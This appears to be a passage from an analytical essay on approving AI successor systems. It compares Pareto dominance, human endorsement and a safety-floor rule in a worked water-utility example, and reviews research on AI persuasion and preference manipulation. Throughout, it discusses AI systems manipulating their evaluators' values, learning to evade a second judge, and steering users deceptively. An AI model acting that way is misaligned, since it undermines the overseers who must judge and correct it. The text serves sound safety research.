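An evaluator with perfectly accurate beliefs still has to weigh the river against the bills, and conversation can also change how much weight they give each. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks.

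Each chatbot strengthened the way of thinking it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to go by consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The dilemmas were the same, so participants may partly have remembered the answers they had reached with the chatbot. But Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's views on public policy.

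In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the wrongness of everyday misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if the rating was below five and a more lenient one if it was above. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1 and were at 7.0 two weeks later.

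This evidence is weaker. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer twice. The comparison scenarios started at an average of 5.4, so they would hardly have shown that tendency. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but the sample is small. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing, but people who had noticed might have given the same ratings.

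Participants in these experiments talked to one partner for a short time and heard no organised reply, so their answers fall well short of the informed, careful reflection that reflective endorsement requires. A defender can fairly say that the experiments show how easily ordinary approval moves, and that an evaluator who met the definition would resist. But the city has no such evaluator. It has council members with a briefing pack and a free afternoon, who are much closer to the participants than to the evaluator in the definition.

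### Reflection with more than one destination

Evaluators may not arrive at a single answer even if nobody misleads them and they have all the time they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the resulting preferences can change or conflict across contexts. More reflection might then create a new preference, and reflecting differently might have created a different one.

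Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of intricate light patterns that the present Joe can see no appeal in, and warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or gone wrong along the way, and on the view Carlsmith examines, there is no independent truth about value that could settle which.

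The order in which people learn things may matter even if they eventually learn all of them. Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. After reading it, the altruist would say yes, but only because the novel had turned them into an egoist.

The city could face the same difficulty without a manipulator. Suppose an evaluator ends up with $r = 1$ after visiting the river and then meeting families in debt to the water company, but with $r = 0.8$ after meeting the families first. The evaluator learns the same true facts and approves B in either order, but approves D only after meeting the families first. Whoever schedules the visits can therefore decide whether the evaluator approves D without lying or leaving anything out.

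We can't easily say which process is right without relying on the attitudes it is supposed to judge. If the right process is whichever one the person's present attitudes favour, the person can't be mistaken about which to trust, and those attitudes may conflict. If it is whichever one their idealised attitudes would favour, someone must first choose how to idealise them. People's approval of the process afterwards doesn't show that it was right either. As Carlsmith notes, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they came to see what matters.

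He also gives the best reply, which is to tolerate some vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Similarly, a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks. In the water case, any sensible process will reject a plan that is worse than the baseline on cost and the river and better on nothing, and B passes whenever $r$ is above 0.4. The verdicts differ on close cases like D, where wrongly admitting the plan makes the city only five weighted points worse off.

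That is reassuring if honest reflection always leaves $r$ near 1, but Carlsmith gives no reason to assume it does. The reassurance also depends on the example's stipulation that $r$ is really 1. Someone who thinks that endorsement is what makes a plan good can't call admitting D a mistake until they have chosen a process, and the two schedules give them no reason to prefer either verdict.

### When evaluators give their verdict

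The city could ask for a verdict before it adopts D or after people have lived with it. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* illustrates the general puzzle with the decision to become a parent. Someone who expects parenthood to change their values has to choose between relying on the values they hold now and relying on those they will hold when they feel the effects.

Residents who swim in the river would refuse D. Ten years after the city adopts it, many residents have never seen anyone swim there, and everyone is used to low bills. If their $r$ has settled at 0.5, they sincerely endorse D. Nobody has lied to them or tried to change their values, but the residents of ten years earlier would not have accepted the change, so it counts as drift. The later self that Kanwal and Tran appoint as judge could have drifted in the same way.

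The city could avoid this by holding everyone to the values of the first evaluators, but that would also prevent moral progress. To tell drift from progress, the city would have to know whether the earlier residents would have accepted the change after hearing the reasons for it, and by then nobody can ask them.

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the series of posts it belongs to, concludes that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Ammann judges legitimacy by how the change came about, because the old and new values each tend to look better by their own standards.

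One of Ammann's characters finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't be what is wrong with the second case. She proposes, as a starting point, that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. A third character, who picks up an obsession with jazz from a recommendation algorithm, falls in between.

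This gives the city some things to check, such as whether evaluators can choose their own witnesses or end a briefing when they like. But skilled manipulators leave people feeling in charge, and some good changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be stopped halfway. The residents who grew up beside the ruined river are even harder to classify. Nobody forced them to stop caring about it, but they never chose to, and they can't experience the river as it was to find out what they are missing.

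### Making approval harder to win

Defenders of endorsement can let someone argue the other side instead of relying on a briefing from an interested party and a quick vote. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of conversations in which an AI had promoted conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting them. These results are encouraging, but a correction requires someone who knows which claims are false, and the successor may understand the water system better than any of the city's advisers. A rival AI could answer each of the successor's claims, which might cancel the successor's advantage or might just give the evaluators twice as much to check.

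The city could also slow the successor down. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent about 90 seconds apart, reduced its effect by 4.2 points. That put it level with the coached human debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. A shift of that size could easily be enough to win approval for a plan as close as D.

Waiting seems to help more. In September 2026, the same researchers asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the same held for the city's evaluators, waiting six months before a final vote would remove most of the effect of a single conversation.

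But the effect of the human persuaders also fell, from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4, so waiting may weaken the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones. The researchers also didn't ask participants to spend the intervening months reflecting. A successor that runs the water supply could talk to its evaluators every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

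Several evaluators should be harder to fool than one, provided that they don't all make the same mistake. If a misleading case for D wins over any one evaluator with probability 0.3, and the city requires three evaluators to agree, it succeeds with probability

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

when their errors are independent. If they share a blind spot, so that whatever fools one fools all three, the probability stays at 0.3. Unanimity also makes wrong blocks more likely. If each evaluator independently approves B with probability 0.9, all three approve it with probability 0.729.

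Williams and colleagues added a second judge, another language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the therapy chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the second model let through, and the booking assistant replaced its lies with steering that was harder to detect. Training an AI on a second judge's verdicts also trains it to get past that judge.

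Williams and colleagues point to one advantage of outside evaluators. An AI usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't tailor its approach to their individual weaknesses. The city could therefore hide its evaluators' names and past votes from the successor. But the successor could still use arguments that work on most people, and a secret panel is harder for residents to hold to account.

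### What the floor changes

If all these safeguards fail, the successor may be able to win approval for anything. Without a floor, the city would then accept E, at a loss of 220 weighted points, and would accept far worse plans if the successor proposed them. With the floor, E fails however persuasive the case for it, provided its scores are reported honestly. The worst plan the evaluator can authorise scores (90, 80, 0, 0), which loses all sixty points of cost performance and all fifty of river health, a total of 110 weighted points. The floor doesn't limit harm to anything the city doesn't score.

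The floor also keeps staff override at 80, so staff remain as able as before to reverse D if somebody recognises the mistake. But evaluators who approved D may not see it as a mistake, and restoring the river would take much longer than restoring the old pumping schedule.

Inside the endorsement zone, evaluators are as easy to mislead as they would be without a floor. B and D have the same protected scores, so evaluators can't use those scores to choose between them. A misleading argument that has a 0.3 probability of getting D approved in a city without a floor has the same probability in a city with one. The probability may even be slightly higher if evaluators take less care over a plan they know has passed the safety comparison.

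## Which errors of each standard the combined rule keeps

The floor wrongly blocks C, and a manipulated evaluator wrongly approves D, so the combined rule makes both kinds of mistake. The number of mistakes depends on what the successor proposes, but some limits on those mistakes hold for any set of proposals.

### Where the rule can go wrong

A proposal that dominates the baseline always meets the floor, so only these cases can arise:

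| Dominates the baseline? | Endorsed? | Meets the floor? | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Accept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | Reject |
| No | No | Yes or no | Reject |

When dominance and endorsement give the same verdict on a proposal, the combined rule gives that verdict too. If both are right about a proposal, their verdicts are the same, so the combined rule is also right. It can therefore be wrong only about proposals that at least one of them gets wrong.

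The same reasoning counts against the combined rule when both standards are wrong, because the rule then gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a plan would raise costs slightly and improve the river greatly, but the evaluator rejects it out of distrust of anything new. The plan doesn't dominate the baseline because it raises costs, and the combined rule also rejects it because meeting the floor isn't enough without endorsement. The city therefore loses a good plan.

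The combined rule accepts every change that dominates the baseline, so it never blocks a good change that dominance alone would admit. It accepts other changes only if they are endorsed, so dominance or endorsement alone would have admitted any bad change it admits. It therefore admits at most as many bad changes as the two standards do when their totals are added together. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a similar limit for medicine. If doctors count a patient as ill when either of two tests is positive, their false positive rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates.

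Dominance accepts a bad change only when the scores are wrong or the city has left something important off its list. For example, an evaluator might refuse proposal A because it closes a depot, but the combined rule would accept it.

If the evaluator endorses a proposal that doesn't dominate the baseline, the floor determines whether it passes. The rule is in effect a majority vote among dominance, endorsement and the floor. Berger, Analytis and colleagues study a similar procedure in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). A human and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second human decides. On six sets of real cases, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this procedure was more accurate than a majority vote among three humans, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points.

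Part of the benefit of such procedures comes from having judges who make different mistakes. If all three judges are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues derive gives an accuracy of

$$0.8^2 + 2(0.8^2 \times 0.2) = 0.896.$$

The city can't expect the floor to help as much, because the floor uses the same scores as dominance. If someone inflates the water safety score, a bad proposal may pass both comparisons, and the evaluator's refusal makes no difference. The procedure that Berger and colleagues tested also did worse than the AI alone on all six sets of cases, so combining judges can outperform some of those judges without matching the best one.

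### The five proposals

The evaluator endorses all five proposals in the water example, so the three rules give these verdicts:

| | Value against baseline | Dominance | Endorsement | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B | +15 | Reject (wrong) | Accept | Accept |
| C | +60 | Reject (wrong) | Accept | Reject (wrong) |
| D | −5 | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) |
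| E | −220 | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject |
| Total value accepted | | +25 | −125 | +35 |

Each rule makes two mistakes. The combined rule shares one with dominance and the other with endorsement, so it inherits some of the flaws of each. If we treat the proposals as five separate decisions, the city also gains the most under the combined rule, though only ten points more than under dominance and far less than the 100 points it would gain with no mistakes.

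A critic could choose a less favourable set of proposals, such as C and D alone. Dominance is right about D and endorsement is right about C, but the combined rule is wrong about both. If the successor offers only B and E, dominance and endorsement again make one mistake each, but the combined rule makes none. The combined rule can therefore do worse or better than either standard alone, depending on whether the floor mostly blocks bad proposals or good ones. That balance may change if the successor learns what the floor allows.

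The city would naturally compare scores first and consult the evaluator only if the scores didn't settle the question. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice in medicine, where doctors use a second test only for patients whose first result is indeterminate. This saves work, but Fanshawe and colleagues also warn that if testing stops after a negative first result, even an excellent second test can't correct a false negative. The city has the same problem with C, which the evaluator would approve for good reasons but never considers because the floor rejects it first. A better evaluator might refuse D, but it still wouldn't get to consider C.

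### Protecting more dimensions

Each dimension the city adds to the protected list is another ground for rejecting a proposal under the floor, which moves the rule from "dominance or endorsement" towards dominance alone. If adding a dimension changes the number of errors, it can therefore only reduce wrong admissions or increase wrong blocks.

| Protected dimensions | Accepted | Wrong admissions | Wrong blocks | Total value accepted |
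|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E | D, E | None | −125 |
| Water safety, staff override | A, B, D | D | C | +35 |
| Those two and river health | A, B | None | C | +40 |
| Those two and cost performance | A, D | D | B, C | +20 |
| All four | A | None | B, C | +25 |

If the city protects river health as the third dimension, the rule blocks D and still allows B. If it protects cost performance instead, the rule blocks B and allows D. The city would have to know which dimensions bad proposals tend to worsen before it could tell which addition was better.

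Berger and colleagues can adjust their procedure in a similar way, by changing how readily the AI gives a positive answer. If the AI always answers positively, only one human needs to do so, and if it never does, both humans must. But protecting more dimensions can never make the combined rule require both dominance and endorsement, because a proposal that dominates the baseline meets every possible floor.

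A floor on a long list of dimensions can rule out almost every proposal. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to score above or below the baseline on each dimension, independently of the others. It then meets a floor on $k$ dimensions with probability $1/2^k$, which is a quarter for two dimensions and less than one in a thousand for ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to show how quickly dominance stops distinguishing between options as objectives are added. In its simulated problems, fewer than 5 per cent of options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty. A capable successor should be more likely to meet the floor than this calculation suggests, but the probability falls when a gain on one dimension tends to mean a loss on another.

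Random measurement error adds to the wrong blocks. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify decides whether to release a change to its product. Among other conditions, at least one measure that the change was meant to improve must have improved, and tests must show that no "guardrail" measure has fallen by more than a set margin. If each guardrail test has an 80 per cent chance of clearing a change that does no harm, ten independent tests will all clear it with probability

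$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107.$$

As a remedy, Schultzberg and colleagues propose collecting enough data for each test to pass a harmless change about 98 per cent of the time. The risk of releasing a harmful change needs no such correction, because a change has to pass every guardrail, so adding more doesn't make a harmful change more likely to get through. But more data would not help C, because it really does score one point lower on water safety.

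Adding a dimension can change how the combined rule reaches its verdict, even if that dimension is unprotected. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was a Pareto improvement on two measures. On those measures alone, the rule would have accepted the model without consulting anyone. If monitorability, which fell, had been included as an unprotected dimension, an evaluator would have had to decide. The fall was probably not a measurement error, because the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol for outputs of most lengths.

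### A thousand proposals

Five proposals are too few to show how often each mistake occurs, so suppose a successor makes 1,000, of which 400 are good and 600 are bad. These numbers are invented, and no city would know them in advance.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dominate the baseline and endorsed | 60 | 0 |
| Endorsed, meet the floor, do not dominate | 240 | 30 |
| Endorsed, breach the floor | 60 | 60 |
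| Not endorsed, do not dominate | 40 | 510 |

Dominance accepts the 60 good proposals at the top and nothing else. Endorsement accepts 360 good proposals and 90 bad ones. The combined rule accepts 300 good proposals and 30 bad ones. If a wrong admission costs $c$ times as much as a wrong block, the total costs are:

| | Wrong blocks | Wrong admissions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 340 | 0 | $340$ |
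| Endorsement | 40 | 90 | $40 + 90c$ |
| Combined rule | 100 | 30 | $100 + 30c$ |

The combined rule costs less than endorsement when

$$100 + 30c < 40 + 90c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 1,$$

and less than dominance when

$$100 + 30c < 340, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 8.$$

The combined rule therefore has the lowest total loss of the three when $c$ is between 1 and 8. If $c$ is below 1, the city should drop the floor and rely on the evaluator alone. If $c$ is above 8, it should accept only dominating proposals.

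Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to treat. By the standard threshold in Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), a doctor who can't test further should treat a patient only if the probability of disease is at least $l/(l+b)$, where $l$ is the harm of treating a healthy person and $b$ is the benefit of treating an ill one. For the city, $l$ is $c$ and $b$ is 1, so it should accept a group of proposals when the share of good ones is at least $c/(c+1)$. Eight-ninths of the endorsed proposals that meet the floor without dominating are good, so the city should accept that group for any $c$ up to 8. Only half of the endorsed proposals that breach the floor are good, so it should accept that group only if $c$ is at most 1.

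Böttcher and Felder applied their method to tests for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and heart disease. In each case, the best choice and order of tests depended on how likely the disease was as well as on the costs and benefits of treatment. The city's choice also depends on how common bad proposals are. If the successor made twice as many bad proposals, and each test caught the same share of them as before, the combined rule would be best for $c$ between 0.5 and 4. A city that put $c$ at 5 should then switch to dominance, even though its values and tests had not changed.

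### What the floor adds

In this example, dominance and endorsement give different results for 390 proposals, of which 300 are good and 90 are bad. Without a floor, the city would have to accept all of them or none.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analysed this choice for an organisation with two equally skilled reviewers who err independently. Suppose each reviewer approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. If the organisation requires both to approve, it accepts 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones. If one approval is enough, it accepts 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that the organisation should require both approvals when the projects the reviewers disagree on would lose value overall.

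For the city, accepting all 390 disputed proposals is worthwhile only when $300 > 90c$, or $c$ is below about 3.3. The floor lets the city separate the 270 that are mostly good from the 120 that are half bad. When dominance and endorsement each have a loss of 340, the combined rule has a loss of 200.

The combined rule does better than an average of the two standards. If the city instead rolled a die for each proposal, using dominance two times in three and endorsement the rest of the time, it would admit 30 bad proposals on average, as the combined rule does, but would wrongly block 240 good ones instead of 100.

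*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* plots each rule by the share of bad cases and the share of good cases it accepts, then draws the tightest outer boundary around the points. A rule can be the best choice for some combination of error weights and base rates only if it lies on the upper part of that boundary. The combined rule does so here because the floor stops 60 of the 90 endorsed bad proposals and only 60 of the 300 good ones in dispute. If the floor had stopped a third of each, the rule would have wrongly blocked 140 proposals and wrongly admitted 60, and the city could have matched it by rejecting a third of endorsed proposals at random. Defenders of the combined rule need to show that, among endorsed proposals, those that breach the floor are more likely to be bad than those that meet it.

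### How much harm each error does

So far, every wrong admission has had the same cost, although E is 44 times as bad as D. Suppose that the disputed proposals are worth as much as the ones in the water example. Good proposals are like B if they meet the floor and like C if they breach it, and bad ones are like D or E in the same way. Leaving aside the 40 good proposals that all three rules block, the losses in weighted points are:

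- Dominance: $240 \times 15 + 60 \times 60 = 7{,}200$
- Endorsement: $30 \times 5 + 60 \times 220 = 13{,}350$
- Combined rule: $60 \times 60 + 30 \times 5 = 3{,}750$

Endorsement and the combined rule make 130 mistakes each, but endorsement loses more than three times as many points, nearly all of them from plans like E. Endorsement would lose less than the combined rule if the bad plans that breach the floor lost fewer than 60 points each on average, because the floor would then lose more by blocking plans like C than it saved by blocking those bad plans.

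These totals still leave out the floor's limit on the worst case. If the scores are accurate, a plan that meets the floor can lose at most 110 weighted points, all on unprotected dimensions, so the rule's 30 wrong admissions can't lose more than 3,300 points between them. With endorsement alone, a single plan that reduced water safety to zero and changed nothing else would lose 900. (These limits apply to separate decisions against one baseline, and losses on unprotected dimensions can build up if the baseline moves.)

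Researchers who train decision-making software have used floors for the same purpose. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) lets a user choose what a new policy should optimise, but requires the policy to do about as well as the existing one on every objective, with high probability. This limits the damage if the user specifies the wrong goal. Because the requirement protects every objective, it is closer to dominance than to the combined rule.

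*SNPL* (2025) protects only selected outcomes. For each, a new policy must keep a set share of the existing policy's value, and a share of 100 per cent gives a strict floor. The paper offers one method whose guarantee holds for any amount of data and another whose guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows very large. The first is more cautious, but the second finds better policies in practice, so a firmer guarantee against harm still means giving up some improvements.

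## What formal models of changing preferences show

A successor can win approval by improving its proposal or by changing the evaluator's preferences to favor the proposal it already has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an AI that can change its evaluator's preferences, and uses it to compare eight ways of judging such an AI. One of these combines a restriction with an approval test, much as floor-plus-endorsement standards do.

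### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the AI takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. A fixed reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores each step. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's outlook, $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each outlook has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change the outlook as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of each combination of the two at the next step:

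$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same step can now have several scores, one for each outlook, and nothing in the model settles which of them counts.

In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The scores for one step are:

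| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob can judge what the AI would do after his outlook changes. With his original outlook, he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to convert him again if he ever recovers, so no policy is best by both outlooks.

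### Asking Bob before, during or after

Suppose the AI runs for three steps, starting with the original Bob. It can leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories throughout. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Outlook used for scoring | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: the one he starts with | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time: the one he has at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
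| Final: the one he ends with | 30 | 300 |

Final reward depends on the person's later approval. People often understand an experience better afterwards, but here the AI determines what preferences they will have when they look back. Conversion scores higher, 100 to 10, even if the AI acts only once. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

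Real-time reward at least counts Bob's initial dislike of the theories, but his later enthusiasm soon outweighs it. Even if the original Bob scored conversion at −1,000 instead of −100, conversion would still win from the thirteenth step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two outlooks and an irreversible change. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average score per step afterwards is higher than it could ever be without the change.

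The original Bob could instead make his dislike grow with the time he would spend converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

An AI that maximises initial reward relies on earlier approval and leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Relying on earlier approval also doesn't always stop an AI from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step at −10.

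A defender of reflective endorsement can say that it means none of the eight objectives, since the converted Bob is hardly an informed and careful judge. The closest is "privileged reward", which scores everything by one chosen outlook, whether or not the person ever holds it. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example. They have no objection if someone chooses an outlook that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone could put a person into the idealised state to find out what they would say, or reliably infer it from ordinary people's answers.

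### Forbidding influence and then asking for approval

One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, constrained real-time reward, begins with a ban on influence. The AI may use only policies under which the person's outlook develops as it would have if the AI had done nothing. Over $H$ steps, with $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of doing nothing, the requirement is

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

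The AI picks the policy with the highest real-time reward from this set. Like the combined rule, this procedure applies a restriction first and then an approval test.

The restriction protects Bob, because the AI can't improve its score by converting him. But under it, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried. In the one exception, a recommender showed ordinary news instead of clickbait, which is roughly what they would expect it to do by default.

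The same ban would stop a tutor from giving a pupil a love of mathematics. In another of the examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. The scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would forbid the AI to convert Bob and allow it to nudge Diana, but no rule that looks only at the scores can do both. (Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that nudging Diana is right, since she may simply want to be left alone.)

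This suggests that adding a restriction to an approval test may not be enough to avoid both kinds of mistake. But the caution here comes from what the restriction protects. A successor can change pumps, prices and pipes while keeping water safety at 90, but it can hardly do anything useful for people without changing what some of them think.

### Requiring every outlook to agree

ParetoUD, another objective that Carroll and colleagues devised, allows influence if nobody the person could become would object to the policy as a whole. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of a policy when outlook $\theta$ judges every step. A policy passes when

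$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

An outlook is reachable if some policy could bring it about, even if the AI never uses that policy. The AI then chooses a passing policy that no other passing policy Pareto-dominates. In effect, ParetoUD is Pareto dominance with a person's possible outlooks in place of the dimensions.

Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could encourage either career, and Taylor would come to prefer whichever one it chose. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career, though it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Bob's two outlooks conflict over conversion, so under ParetoUD the AI has to leave him alone.

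Inaction always passes ParetoUD, so Kanwal and Tran object that the objective would probably often lead the AI to do nothing. But the AI chooses inaction only when no outlook ranks another passing policy above it. How often that happens depends on how much the outlooks disagree.

The water example shows how much room agreement can leave. Suppose that the only reachable outlooks are those of residents who value a point of river health at one point of cost performance, and those of residents who have grown used to a neglected river and value it at half a point. Both groups give a point of water safety the usual weight of ten. If the predecessor's performance replaces inaction as the baseline, the changes in value are:

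| Proposal | River point worth 1 | River point worth 0.5 | Everyone agrees to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | +25 | Yes |
| B | +15 | +2.5 | Yes |
| C | +60 | +40 | Yes |
| D | −5 | +15 | No |
| E | −220 | −242.5 | No |

This test classifies all five changes correctly, including C, which the floor wrongly blocks. In general, if the scores are accurate and at least one reachable outlook weighs everything correctly, no bad change can pass, because it is worse than the baseline by that outlook. But good changes can fail. B would fail if the successor could persuade somebody that a point of river health was worth only 0.3 points of cost performance, because B would be worth −2.5 by that person's outlook. The test therefore gets stricter as the successor gets more persuasive, even if it never persuades anyone.

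ParetoUD can also permit doubtful influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI could frighten him about dehydration until he aimed for three. Under ParetoUD, the AI should do this, though Carroll and colleagues call the result hard to assess. Charlie ends up drinking the amount he originally wanted, but he scores it at −5, whereas without the new worry he would have scored it at 0. ParetoUD doesn't account for this drop because it never compares scores across outlooks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about changing from one outlook to another.

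The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Of the remaining two, "natural shifts" uses the outlooks the person would have had without the AI, so it still pushes Derek into poetry. "Myopic reward" counts only the next step, so it still permits clickbait, which is rewarded immediately.

The examples are tiny, and the researchers chose both the scores and the judgments about which influence is desirable. One example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but not to estimate how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also don't prove that every other objective must fail. They are cautiously hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

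The simulated training by Williams and colleagues supports the warning about approval, but it didn't test constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD.

### The combined rule applied to Bob

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss the combined rule, but it is easy to apply to their example. The dimensions are Bob's total scores over three steps, one by his original outlook and one by the conspiracy theorist's, and the baseline is leaving him alone. Leaving him alone scores 30 by the original outlook and −300 by the conspiracy theorist's, while converting him scores −300 and 300. If the city asks Bob for his endorsement afterwards, he will approve.

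| Protected outlooks | Does conversion meet the floor? | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No | Reject |
| Original only | No | Reject |
| Conspiracy theorist only | Yes | Accept |
| Neither | Yes | Accept |

If the city protects both outlooks, the combined rule becomes dominance, as it does whenever every dimension is protected. Endorsement then has no effect, and the rule is as cautious as ParetoUD. If the city doesn't protect the original outlook, the rule permits the manipulation, because the only version of Bob who objects no longer exists when the city asks.

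Protecting only the original outlook works for Bob, but it fails for Diana because it would stop the AI trainer from nudging her. It would also fail if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist before the AI arrived, since it would protect that outlook and let the AI keep him as he was. Initial reward makes the same mistakes. The city could get the same results without a floor by asking for Bob's endorsement at the start.

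A floor on water safety and staff override corresponds to the last row of the table, because converting a resident need not lower either score. The city could add residents' outlooks to the floor, but it would then have to decide which ones deserve protection.

The choice of baseline also matters. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with having no AI, whereas the combined rule compares it with the predecessor. Suppose the predecessor has been converting its users and the successor would stop. Switching to the successor raises the total from −300 to 30 by the original outlook, but lowers it from 300 to −300 by the conspiracy theorist's. If the city protects both outlooks, it has to reject the successor and keep the predecessor, which converts people.

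Endorsement does have an advantage over the eight objectives. A panel that the AI hasn't influenced could find out that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise does give Diana more energy, and so treat the two cases differently even though their scores are identical. The combined rule allows for such a panel but includes no method for keeping the AI from influencing its members.

### A limited budget for influence

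Kanwal and Tran would limit influence instead of forbidding it. Their AI tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. Besides the later self's endorsement, one constraint compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy, $\pi$, with those they would have had under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$. The gap at time $t$ is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

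where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways things might go and $d$ is some measure of distance. The AI must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

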